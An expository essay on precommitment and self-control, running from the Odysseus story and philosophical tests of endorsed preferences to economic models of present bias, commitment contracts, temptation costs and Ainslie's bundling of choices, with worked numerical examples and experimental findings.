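# Precommitment and self-control: how agents act on the preferences they endorse

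## Endorsed preferences, temptation and three ways of guarding against it

Precommitment is acting now to remove a later option, or to make it less attractive, in order to keep to a course one already thinks best. It is part of the wider subject of self-control, which philosophers have argued about since Socrates and which psychologists and economists now study with experiments and formal models. Writers in all these fields often return to the story of Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) and the Sirens. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Odysseus that the Sirens' song bewitches every sailor who comes near, so that he never gets home, and tells him how to hear it safely. Odysseus stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he does beg, two of the crew add more rope, and the men untie him only when the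 song is out of earshot.

Odysseus knows in advance what he will want, judges that acting on it would ruin him, and has himself tied up before the desire arises. The ropes don't weaken the desire, which is as strong as Circe said it would be. He also gives up very little by being tied. He could have put wax in his own ears too, but then he would have missed the song, and the Sirens promise their listeners knowledge of everything that happens on earth. The Dickinson College Commentaries describe Circe's advice as a way of "experiencing their power without penalty". Odysseus has an advantage over most people because a goddess told him exactly when and how his wishes would change. People trying to give up cigarettes or save for old age have to work this out from their own past lapses.

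### Which preferences an agent endorses

Most readers side with the Odysseus who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast over the Odysseus who later strains at the ropes. It is harder to say why, since they are the same man, both want something badly, and the later one, if anything, knows more about the song. (How far doctors and courts should side with the earlier self in real cases is a separate question.) Philosophers and economists have three main tests for deciding which preference counts.

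One test is what the agent would want if he knew the facts. Richard Brandt, a moral philosopher, treated a desire as rational only if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995), a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person confronts the desire with the relevant information, vividly and repeatedly, and sees whether the desire remains. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical discussion of the idea, gives the example of a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 he will be in great fear of dying from lung cancer, but for whom 60 is too far away to worry about. If facts and logic would extinguish his desire to start smoking, the desire fails the test.

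Brandt's patient has to consider only the available relevant information, as Velleman (1988) explains. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, requires more. He imagines an ordinary person, A, and an idealised version of the same person, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes about means to ends. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. Railton asks what A+ would want for A, rather than for himself, because their needs differ. For example, A+ wants no more information for himself, but he may very much want A to look for some.

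Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, but on balance he would want Lonnie to want them. Railton sums up a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

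Nobody can run this test in full. Railton concedes that giving a person so much information might change the desires we were trying to measure. He thinks this is a reason to be cautious in saying what a person's interests are, but does not show that there are none. There may also be no definite fact about what A+ would want. In reply, Railton tentatively suggests building up from small cases, where we are fairly confident how someone's desires would change if his beliefs changed in some limited way. He also allows that a person can become convinced that a desire is a mistake and still have it. Lonnie may still want the milk after someone has explained dehydration to him, and self-control is largely a matter of what to do about the desire that remains.

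Harry Frankfurt proposed a different test in 1971, and a Pomona College course page lays out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a narrower kind of second-order desire, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to move him to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The unwilling addict has the craving and wants not to act on it. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but never considers whether he wants to be moved by it, so there is nothing for him to endorse. On this test, a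 smoker who wishes he were not a smoker endorses not smoking, however strong his craving is.

According to the course page, a person's second-order desires may come from an upbringing he did not choose, and may not be what he really wants. For example, someone whose parents taught her to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure may wish she did not want it, but be better off ignoring that wish. And if second-order desires need checking, third-order desires may need checking too.

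In an experiment, the easiest test of which preference an agent endorses is what the agent prefers well before the choice. Bermúdez gives the standard illustration in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*. Someone who prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow will probably prefer $11 in 101 days to $10 in 100 days, though the extra wait is one day in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the same pattern in a woman who wants a decent retirement but who, as each opportunity to save approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence before she cuts her spending. She always plans to save and may never do it. By this test she endorses saving, because she prefers it when the choice is still distant.

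The three tests ordinarily give the same result. If a smoker has read the statistics, wishes the craving away and plans every evening not to smoke the next day, his preference for not smoking passes all three. The tests can give different results for the willing addict, another of Frankfurt's characters, who is delighted with his condition. He wants to be moved by his desire for the drug, and we can suppose that he would also choose it a week ahead. Suppose too that he is badly wrong about what the drug is doing to his liver, and that if he knew, he would want himself to want to stop. His preference for the drug then passes Frankfurt's test and the distance test but fails the information test. A different addict might stay willing even when well informed, since Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that not-very-appetising things are essential to their flourishing.

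An endorsed preference is best understood as one that the agent keeps when informed, calm and considering the whole period at stake. The addict who is wrong about his liver therefore does not endorse taking the drug, however content he is. The agent must consider the whole period because distance from the choice is not enough. The 20-year-old can be calm a week before his next cigarette and still give almost no weight to being 60. Temptation is a temporary pull towards an option that the endorsed preference ranks lower. Experimenters cannot observe endorsement directly, so they usually use what people choose ahead of time as a stand-in, which is fair only to the extent that people knew what they were choosing.

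### Three failures, and changing one's mind for a good reason

A smoker decides on Sunday to quit. On Wednesday evening, outside a bar, she lights a cigarette. Quite different things may have gone wrong.

A smoker may light a cigarette while thinking that she should not. Philosophers use Aristotle's word, akrasia, for acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that "better judgement" means the agent's judgement about which option is better overall, whether or not that judgement is wise. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone ever acts against it. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied that the pleasures of the moment can overrule knowledge, and held that people who take the second glass of wine have miscalculated the pleasures and pains to come. In the *Republic*, Plato described a conflict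 between rational and irrational parts of the soul, which the irrational parts sometimes win.

She may instead have changed her mind. Outside the bar, one cigarette seems harmless, maybe even sensible after a hard week, and she smokes it without thinking she should do otherwise. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that many everyday lapses are judgement shifts like this one, in which temptation changes what the agent thinks best.

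Or her preferences may have changed. On Sunday, the cigarette and the better health were both some way off, and she preferred the health. By Wednesday, the cigarette is seconds away and she prefers it. This is time inconsistency, which means ranking the same two options differently as the moment of choice approaches, without new information. An agent can be time-inconsistent without judging which option is best all things considered. Experiments cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that other animals also discount the future in this way, including pigeons, which presumably make no such judgements.

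A smoker can experience more than one of these in a single evening. If her preference reverses but her judgement doesn't, the result is akrasia. If her judgement changes too, it is a judgement shift. A locked cupboard stops her in either case. Reminding her of what she thought best might help if she is akratic, because she still thinks it, but after a judgement shift she will reply that she has changed her mind.

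Revising a plan because something has changed is not a failure of self-control. If the smoker planned to quit with nicotine patches and they give her a rash, it is not weakness to drop them. If Lonnie had sworn on the plane to drink nothing but milk, he should break the oath as soon as a doctor tells him he is dehydrated. But people who are tempted also find reasons to change their plans, and many of those reasons are true. One cigarette does very little harm, for example, but the smoker already knew that when she decided on Sunday to quit.

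Holton uses this point in his account of weakness of will, which starts from resolutions, the intentions people form to withstand contrary desires they expect. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. A rough check for the smoker is whether her reason for revising her resolution is new since Sunday, and whether she will still accept it on Thursday morning.

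### Restrictions, routines and planning around impulses

Suppose she wants to do better next week. She can restrict herself externally, for example by giving her cigarettes to a friend, or by giving the friend $200 to keep if she smokes before the end of the month. Bermúdez has similar examples, such as giving one's car keys to a friend or agreeing to forfeit money for a missed workout. The $200 is a hard commitment, because failure has a material cost. Telling everyone at work that she has quit is a soft commitment, because the penalty for failing is embarrassment. With either kind, she exercises self-control on Sunday, while it is still easy.

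She can also rely on a routine of reasoning when the craving comes. She might adopt a personal rule, which is a policy for a whole class of choices that she keeps because one lapse makes later lapses more likely. Outside the bar, she then considers whether to go on being someone who doesn't smoke, instead of weighing the tiny harm of one cigarette. She might make a resolution and refuse to reconsider it. Or she might form an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, such as "if someone offers me a cigarette, I will say I've stopped and go back inside". These routines work only if she carries them out, because nothing outside her prevents her from smoking.

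Bermúdez represents the choice between these two approaches as a small decision tree. When planning, the agent can bind herself, which guarantees the larger, later reward but reduces its net value. Or she can stay unbound until the moment of choice, then either hold out for the larger reward, which decision theorists call being resolute, or take the smaller, immediate one. Judged by her preferences when she made the plan, holding out is better than binding, because she gets the same reward at its full value. She should therefore bind herself only if she doubts that she will hold out. According to Bermúdez, decision theory has not settled whether it can be rational to follow a plan one no longer prefers, or how anyone manages to do it.

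The remaining approach is to plan around the impulse so that it seldom arises. She meets her friends in a café instead of the bar, walks home along a street with no tobacconist, and spends her breaks with the non-smokers. If this works, there may be no struggle to notice. The wax in the crew's ears worked this way, while the ropes were an outside restriction. The approaches can overlap. Keeping no cigarettes in the house means smoking takes more effort, because she has to walk to the shop, and it also spares her the sight of the packet. It is still useful to distinguish the approaches because they fail in different ways. She can find a way round a restriction, or forget a routine after three drinks, and even a carefully planned week can include an unexpected invitation to the bar.

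Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes nonstrategic precommitment, which is binding oneself against temptation, from strategic precommitment, which is committing oneself in order to influence an opponent. A general precommits strategically when he burns the bridge behind his army so that the enemy will expect him to fight. In the mid-1950s, Thomas Schelling wrote about commitment as a bargaining tactic, and Robert Strotz independently built a formal model of an agent who might bind his later self.

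A mechanism is reliable if the agent does the endorsed act, doesn't lose too much, and can still make an exception when one is justified. Chaining herself to a radiator would stop the smoker from smoking, but that alone doesn't make it reliable. Her losses include whatever she gives up by using the mechanism and whatever she loses if it fails, such as the $200. Odysseus's ropes do well on the first two conditions, since the ship gets past the Sirens and he suffers only some chafing. They do badly on the third, because if he had seen a rock ahead and shouted a warning, the crew would have tied him tighter.

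## Formal models of when precommitment pays

Binding oneself has drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only if one would otherwise stray often or badly enough to justify them. Economists began to model this formally with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz imagined a person with a fixed stock to live on, who plans to spread it over the coming years in whatever way looks best to him today. He knows exactly what he will have and what he will enjoy. Strotz left out surprises because anyone might change a plan after one, and he wanted to know whether this person would change his plan without one.

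### Why plans come apart

Whether precommitment helps depends on how the person discounts, that is, how much less weight he gives to a pleasure because it comes later. Strotz's example is drinking champagne next 26 September. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, it will matter just as much when it is closer, but if he cares less about it because it is far off, he will give it more weight as the day approaches.

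A person can value a pleasure more as it approaches and still keep to his plan. Suppose he discounts exponentially, so that every year of delay takes 10% off a pleasure's value. In 1956, a pleasure in 1958 counts 90% as much as one in 1957. The ratio is the same when 1957 arrives, so he divides his money between the two years as he planned. Now suppose that the first year of delay halves the value and each further year takes off 10%. In 1956, he gives 1957 a weight of 0.5 and 1958 a weight of 0.45, so the ratio is again 90%. But when 1957 arrives, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the passing of a year is enough to make him want to spend more in 1957 than he had planned.

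Strotz proved that, of the discount functions based on delay, only exponential discounting ensures that today's best plan will still look best later. In that plan, a little extra consumption, weighted by its delay, is worth the same at every date. As time passes, the delays shorten and the weights change. The old plan stays best only if all the remaining weights grow in the same proportion, which happens only if the weights fall by a constant percentage with each year of delay.

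A person who doesn't discount the future at a constant rate, and doesn't notice, will keep abandoning his plans. Strotz calls him a spendthrift. If he does notice, he can precommit by making the later choice impossible or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Alternatively, he can reject any plan he won't carry out and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz calls consistent planning. A student who knows he won't revise on Saturday night leaves it out of his timetable and starts on Thursday.

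When nothing is uncertain, Strotz's person always prefers to precommit, because he then gets the plan he wants, whereas consistent planning gives him only the best plan he expects to follow. But a person can also precommit in favour of the present. Buying on credit, for example, ties up future income to pay for something enjoyable now.

### Present bias and how far people foresee it

Most later work uses a simpler formula, which Phelps and Pollak had introduced in 1968 to describe how generations care about one another. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the successive choices of one person:

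U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good the present period is for the person, u₁ how good the next one is, and so on. δ is ordinary patience, as in exponential discounting, and β is present bias. A β below 1 reduces the value of every later period by the same proportion, however far off it is. The man who halves the value of the first year has a δ of 0.9 and a β of about 0.56. If β is 1, the formula is exponential and the person's plans are consistent.

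Economists added β so that the model could describe people who are slightly impatient about today but still sensible about next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine a man who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, that 1% would compound daily, and he would care roughly forty times as much about today as about the same day next year, which nobody does. Psychologists had earlier described impatience with a smoother curve, a hyperbola, and Laibson chose the β-δ formula because it behaves in much the same way and is easier to work with.

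Laibson models a person as a series of selves, each in charge for one period and playing a game against the later ones. Today's self wants to save but can't trust tomorrow's self not to spend the money. In his model, the person can buy an asset that takes one period to sell, so she has to decide to spend the proceeds a period ahead, when spending them is not yet tempting. He compares such assets to the goose that laid the golden eggs, which is valuable if left alone but hard to cash in. By his count, over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid, including houses and pension funds.

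People may buy illiquid assets for reasons other than precommitment. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that these assets pay better returns. Someone who sees no danger of raiding her savings may buy them for those returns, because she doesn't expect to need the money for a long time.

How people respond to present bias depends on whether they expect it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person sophisticated if she knows her future β, naive if she believes it will be 1, and partially naive if she believes it will be between its true value and 1. Sophistication usually helps when the cost comes first. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.5 has a leaking pipe, and fixing it will take 4 hours this Saturday, 6 the next, then 9, and 14 on the fourth and last Saturday. If she is naive, she compares 4 hours now with 6 hours next week, which feel like 3, and waits. She reasons the same way every week and ends up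 spending 14 hours. If she is sophisticated, she sees on the second Saturday that waiting would mean spending 14 hours, which feel like 7, so she does the job then in 6.

When the reward is immediate, sophistication can make her worse off. Suppose she has a voucher for one bottle of wine and can use it on any of the same four Saturdays, when the wine will be worth 4, 6, 9 and 14 to her. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the best bottle but gives in on the third Saturday and takes the 9. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so she sees no point in waiting on the second, and therefore none in waiting on the first. She takes the 4. She would gain a great deal by having a friend hold the voucher until the fourth Saturday. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) showed that, in general, sophistication reduces procrastination but makes people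 take immediate rewards too soon. With immediate rewards, a small present bias can severely harm only sophisticated people.

### A penalty for skipping the gym

Suppose a gym visit takes 6 units of effort from a woman now and brings her 10 units of health benefit later. Her β is 0.5, and her δ is 1, so all future dates count equally. The day before, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so present bias doesn't affect the comparison and the visit is worth 10 − 6 = 4. At the gym door, the effort is immediate and the benefit counts for only 5, so the visit is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and she goes home.

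If she is sophisticated, she can agree the day before to a penalty for skipping. If she would feel the penalty at once, any amount above 1 is enough to make her go, so she never incurs it and is better off by 4. O'Donoghue and Rabin insist that present bias applies to when people enjoy or suffer things, not to when they pay. A fine taken from her bank account mostly reduces what she will buy later, so at the door she would count only half of it, and it would have to be above 2.

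A naive woman sees no reason to sign anything, because she expects the visit to seem just as worthwhile when the time comes. Laibson (2018) said in a lecture that naive agents prefer freedom. She misses the gain of 4 but loses nothing else.

A partially naive woman can do worse. Suppose she believes her β is 0.58. She expects the benefit to count for 5.8 when it is time to go, which leaves her only 0.2 short, so she signs up for a penalty of 0.5 to be safe. She has no reason to pick a bigger penalty, and any chance that illness will keep her at home is a reason to pick a small one. When the time comes, she is 1 short. She would rather lose 0.5 than 1, so she skips the gym and takes the penalty. She ends with −0.5, when she would have ended with 0 without the contract.

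Whether a contract helps or harms someone depends on how we measure her welfare. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend long-run utility, which evaluates her outcomes as if β were 1. This is close to asking what she prefers well before the choice. Strotz was more doubtful, and wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". To him, siding with one self against another raised the same difficulties as siding with one person against another.

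The long-run standard assumes that the earlier self judges the activity correctly, and *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) shows why that matters. Rachel is about to start a ten-mile training run and promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. If the threat of losing the money gets her to run, and running is good for her, the contract helps. But when she makes the promise, she may have forgotten how much running hurts. She knows more about that once she is on the road, and the contract may force her to do something that isn't worth doing. Present bias is a good reason to overrule a later self, but the earlier self's ignorance is not, and nobody can tell from Rachel's choices alone which of the two is at work. In what follows, the gym-goer knows the benefit correctly, so the long-run standard is appropriate for judging her choices.

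### Penalties when the cost is uncertain

So far a visit has always cost 6, but in real life some days are harder than others. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum of C, and she learns it only at the door. Nobody else can check how she feels, so the contract can't include an exception for bad days. She ought to go whenever the cost is below 10, but without a contract she goes only when it is below 5.

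A penalty of p, felt at once, gets her to go whenever the cost is below 5 + p. She gains from the extra visits that are worth making, but on all the days when the cost is still too high she stays at home and pays. Putting these together, her expected welfare changes by

[p(10 − C) + p²/2] / C

for any p up to C − 5, at which point she always goes. If C is 10 or less, every visit is worth making and every penalty helps. Trouble begins when some visits are not worth making. Take C = 12 and a penalty of 2. One time in six the cost falls between 5 and 7, and the penalty gets her to make a visit with an average value of 4, for an expected gain of 0.67. But five times in twelve the cost is above 7 and she pays the 2, for an expected loss of 0.83. She would do better with no contract at all. With C = 12, a penalty helps only if it is above 4, because a large penalty is one she seldom has to pay.

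One alternative is to pay her 5 for every visit. She then goes exactly when the cost is below 10, which is when she should. If we count the subsidy as a transfer, so that her gain from it cancels someone else's loss, the improvement is 12.5/C whenever C is at least 10.

| Highest possible cost (C) | Penalties that help | Gain from the best penalty | Gain from a subsidy of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | any | 1.25 | 1.25 |
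| 12 | above 4 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| 14 | above 8 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 16 | none | none | 0.78 |

When C is 12 or 14, the best penalty is so large that she goes every time, including on days when she shouldn't. When C is above 15, a penalty that large is worse than none, and no smaller penalty helps.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the penalty. A penalty of 5 gets her to go on the same days as a subsidy of 5, but it scores worse because the formula treats the fines as lost and the subsidy as a transfer. If the fines went to somebody who valued them as much as she did, and the formula counted that value, the two would score the same. She would still pay the fines, though, so she would have less reason to sign than with the subsidy.

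Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) proved in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* that the result doesn't depend on costs being evenly spread. Roughly, as long as very high costs aren't too rare, no penalty is worth having once she would be right to skip as often as she would skip wrongly. In the gym example this happens at C = 15, where costs from 10 to 15 are as likely as costs from 5 to 10. The woman who thinks her β is 0.58 expects to skip wrongly only when the cost is between 5.8 and 10, so she loses interest in contracts at C = 14.2.

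In the model that Carrera and colleagues use, the fine comes later, so present bias leads people to give less weight to both the fine and the benefits of exercise. A modest fine then looks worst to the people who expect the most present bias, because they expect to pay it most often. Someone may therefore turn down a contract because she correctly expects to be present-biased.

### Why so few people commit

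Strotz asked why people don't precommit more often, and attributed this to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) quantified this, having noticed that hardly anyone sells pure commitment except behavioural economists and their students.

In Laibson's model, a person has one task to do, such as signing up for a pension plan. The task takes an hour of her time, which costs her $20 on average, with any cost from $0 to $40 equally likely on a given day. Each day she learns that day's cost, then either does the task or puts it off and loses $5. Before the first day, she can bind herself, free of charge, to do the task on day one. Laibson sets β at 0.7, a typical estimate, although Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, later put it at 0.55 for members of one American gym.

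She is better off not committing to the deadline. If she commits, she has to do the task on day one, whatever it costs that day, which is $20 on average. If she doesn't, she does the task on the first day it costs less than about $14.70, and the task and the waiting together cost her about $16. Someone with no present bias would do it on the first day it cost less than $20, and would spend $15 in all. Her present bias therefore costs her about $1, while the deadline would cost her about $4 more than not committing.

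She would want a free deadline only if each day's delay costs her between about $11 and $37. If delay costs less, she is better off being free to wait for a good day, and if it costs more, she would do the task at once without a deadline. If she is partially naive and expects a β of 0.85, she sees a use for a deadline only between about $15 and $27, and if she is fully naive she never sees one. Even at the best point in the range, a deadline saves her only about $2. Laibson's rough guess is that a contract costs $5 to set up, including the hassle, so she wouldn't set one up. He calls commitment a "hothouse flower" that survives only in special conditions.

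An example from Laibson's lecture helps explain why the losses can be so small. Suppose effort e brings disutility of e²/2 now and a benefit of e later. The best level of effort is 1, and a present-biased person puts in β. She loses only 1% of the possible net benefit if β is 0.9 and 9% if it is 0.7, because the effort she drops first was barely worth making. If β is 0.5 she loses 25%, which might be worth preventing.

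Laibson's dollar amounts are also small because the task is small. If all the costs of doing and delaying it were a hundred times larger, the best deadline would save about $200, and a $5 contract would be cheap. But the loss of flexibility would remain. Laibson leaves open how many realistic situations make commitment valuable, and thinks people may well accept it when it is free or nearly free.

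A better-designed restriction can give up less flexibility. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a saver who is tempted to overspend but will sometimes have a real need to spend that nobody else can verify. Under certain conditions on how likely the different needs are, the best rule sets a minimum amount of saving and leaves her free to choose any amount above it. She can still respond to ordinary changes in her needs, and the rule limits her only when she wants to spend the most. A gym-goer might similarly commit to two visits a week and leave the days open.

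Beshears and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Illiquidity*, ask the same question about a population of naive savers, who would never ask for a restriction. In their model, a government makes people pay into accounts, charges a penalty for early withdrawals, and returns the penalties to everyone in equal shares, so the money isn't wasted. If everybody has the same β, a single account with a penalty of about 1 − β comes close to the best arrangement, which means a penalty of about 30% when β is 0.7. The reasoning is the same as for the gym-goer, who needed a penalty of 5 because a benefit of 10 shrank to 5 at the door.

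If people differ in β, the best arrangement in the model is close to a pair of accounts, one completely open and one completely locked until retirement. A moderate penalty would hardly affect patient people, while those with the strongest present bias would keep withdrawing and paying it. Such restrictions could also come from private organisations. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) suggests that naive people may join organisations whose members have done well in the past, without knowing that the organisations' restrictions are the reason.

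### When resisting is itself costly

In the β-δ models, removing an option helps only if the person might otherwise have taken it. Anyone who has sat through a long meeting beside a box of doughnuts and eaten none may feel that this leaves something out. Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a model in 2001 in which resisting temptation is unpleasant even when it succeeds. They start from how someone ranks menus, meaning the sets of options she could have in front of her later. Each option x has a value u(x), which is how good she thinks it is, and a temptation value v(x), which is how strongly it pulls at her. Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, write the value of a menu as

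U(menu) = the largest value of u(x) − [v(y) − v(x)], where x is any option on the menu and y is the most tempting one

The term in square brackets is the cost of self-control, which is the pull of the most tempting option minus the pull of the option she takes. When it is time to choose, she picks the option with the largest u + v.

Suppose a dieter gives salad a u of 5 and a v of 0, and cake a u of 1 and a v of 3. If both are on the menu, she takes the salad, because 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 3. Having to resist the cake lowers the menu's value by 3, so it is worth 5 − 3 = 2, while a menu with only salad is worth 5. She would therefore give up anything less than 3 to have the cake removed, even though she eats the salad either way. If the cake's pull, v, rises to 6, she eats the cake, and the menu of both is worth 1, the same as a menu with only cake.

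This model treats the dieter as one agent rather than several conflicting selves. She ranks menus consistently and knows what she will do. Gul and Pesendorfer later extended the model to an unlimited number of periods to explain, without treating preferences as inconsistent, why people switch to the smaller, earlier reward when it becomes immediate. The model also makes welfare easier to judge, because it implies that someone who pays to remove the cake is right that she is better off without it.

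But people also turn down restrictions and then give in to temptation, which the original model can't explain. Kopylov and Noor add a middle stage, in which the person chooses between menus while already partly tempted. In their example, a compulsive gambler thinks it would be better to see a film, but when deciding where to go, she tells herself that a little recreational gambling may be fine, or that she can easily resist once she is at the casino. She goes and gambles too much. If asked before these doubts began, she would have ruled out the casino. An offer of precommitment can therefore come too late, even if it comes before the person faces the temptation.

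Other economists model a person as two kinds of agent. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that writers on precommitment had not dealt with self-control itself. In their model, a planner cares about the person's whole life, while a series of doers each care only about the one period they control. The planner can make a doer feel guilty about spending, which reduces the spending but also makes it less enjoyable. The planner can instead impose a rule, such as an automatic pension deduction, that leaves the doer less to decide. A rule avoids all the guilt but can't adjust when there is a good reason to spend.

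In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) describe a patient long-run self who can change what an impulsive short-run self wants, at a cost. In their example, someone decides at the bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. Nothing at the bank is tempting, so limiting her cash there takes no self-control, and later she can't spend what she didn't bring. If the cost of self-control rises in proportion to the pleasure she gives up, she behaves like Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter. The cost may also rise faster, for example as the square of the pleasure forgone. If cake and wine each offer 3 units of pleasure, resisting one then has a cost of 9, and resisting both together has a cost of 36 instead of 18. She might therefore resist either one alone but give in when she meets both.

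The β-δ model has no such effect, because β stays the same however many other things she is resisting. The models also disagree about the dieter who always takes the salad. If her only problem is present bias, she has no use for a fine on cake, since she never eats it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a fine that reduces the temptation of the cake from 3 to 2 raises the value of her lunch by 1 without changing what she eats. The models are hard to tell apart from the commitments people sign, because a present-biased dieter who expects to slip one day in twenty would also pay something for the fine. One would have to find people who are sure they will resist and see whether they still pay to have the cake taken away.

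## Formal models of personal rules without outside enforcement

A smoker who keeps a personal rule against smoking has no $200 deposit to lose and no locked cupboard to stop her, so she could break the rule at any moment. Gold points out in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* that standard decision theory has trouble explaining why she would keep it. In models that divide a person into successive selves, an earlier self can bind a later one but can't use willpower. Yet people do give up smoking without binding themselves. To explain this, a model must include something that still matters to the smoker when she is tempted.

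### Adding up a series of choices

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks the explanation lies in the shape of the discount curve. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, uses the hyperbola that psychologists had fitted to the choices of people and animals:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what a reward is worth now, A is its size, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. If k is 1 per day, a one-day delay halves a reward's value, but extending a 100-day delay by a day lowers the value by only about 1%.

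Suppose a woman with this k can have 5 now or 10 in a day and a half. The 10 is worth 10/2.5 = 4 to her, so she takes the 5. Two days earlier, the 5 was worth 1.67 and the 10 was worth 2.22, so she would have chosen the 10. She changes her mind half a day before the 5 is due.

Now suppose the same choice comes round every three days, and she compares always taking the 5 with always waiting for the 10.

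| Choices in the series | Value now of always taking the 5 | Value now of always waiting for the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 5.82 |
| 3 | 6.96 | 6.99 |
| 4 | 7.46 | 7.86 |

Waiting is slightly better with three choices and clearly better with four. Only the first 5 gains value from being immediate. In every later pair, both rewards are delayed and she prefers the larger one, as she would when planning ahead. If she discounted exponentially, every later pair would favour the 5 by the same ratio of 5 to 4, so a longer series would make no difference.

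β-δ discounting can produce the same reversal. If β is 0.4 and δ is 1, the first choice is again 5 against 4, but the next is 2 against 4, so two choices are enough. Ainslie objects that this assumes a person who is already patient about everything except today, and he thinks such patience is what a theory of self-control should explain. If δ is low, the later rewards add almost nothing. He compares four rewards of 10, arriving 10 days apart, for someone to whom the first is worth 1 today. Together they are worth 2.15 on a hyperbola but only 1.11 on an exponential curve.

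An obvious loophole is for her to take the 5 today and plan to wait for the 10 on every later occasion. Over four choices, this plan is worth 8.86, more than either policy in the table. She can make the same plan again three days later.

Ainslie closes the loophole by having her treat today's choice as a test case. She doesn't know what she will do in three days, and her best evidence is what she does now, in the same situation. If she takes the 5, she will expect to take it next time too, and can no longer look forward to the series of 10s. Ainslie calls this intertemporal bargaining and compares it to countries avoiding the use of a single nuclear weapon in case nuclear war becomes general. Her later selves won't retaliate, but they may decide that restraint is a waste of effort. On this account, a recovering alcoholic refuses one drink because drinking it would make her less confident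 of staying sober in the future, and without that confidence she has little reason to stay sober tonight.

A lapse can be a net loss for her even if it only partly reduces her confidence that she will wait in future. Taking the 5 today gains her 1. If three more choices are to come, waiting on all of them is worth 1.40 more to her today than giving in on all of them. The lapse is then a net loss if it lowers her chance of waiting on each later occasion by more than 71 percentage points. With ten more choices to come, the difference is 2.87, and a fall of 35 points is enough.

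### Experiments on bundling

Psychologists use the term bundling for making a series of choices all at once. In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested it on students. They first used auctions to find a smaller sum that each student preferred today to a larger one in six days, but no longer preferred when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told the students that the same choice would come up five times, ten days apart. When the students could choose afresh each time, 33% now picked the larger sum, as Bénabou and Tirole (2004) report in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. In another group, who were also told that today's choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, 46% picked the larger sum. When students had to choose for all five occasions at once, 84% picked it.

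The 84% result suggests that people do add up a series roughly as Ainslie supposes. But those students had no rule to keep, because their first choice settled the other four. The group that heard the suggestion was much closer to the smoker's situation, and the difference between its 46% and the 33% could have been due to chance. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

A later experiment by Hofmeyr and colleagues offered students a similar choice every two weeks. According to Ainslie, the smokers among them became more patient both when they had to choose for the whole series and when the experimenters suggested that today's choice predicted the rest. The non-smokers didn't change, perhaps because they were already careful. A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, counted four bundling experiments, three of which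 found an effect. Smokers may respond more to bundling when the series consists of losses, judging by the title finding of *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*. That would suit a rule against smoking, which mostly protects against future harm.

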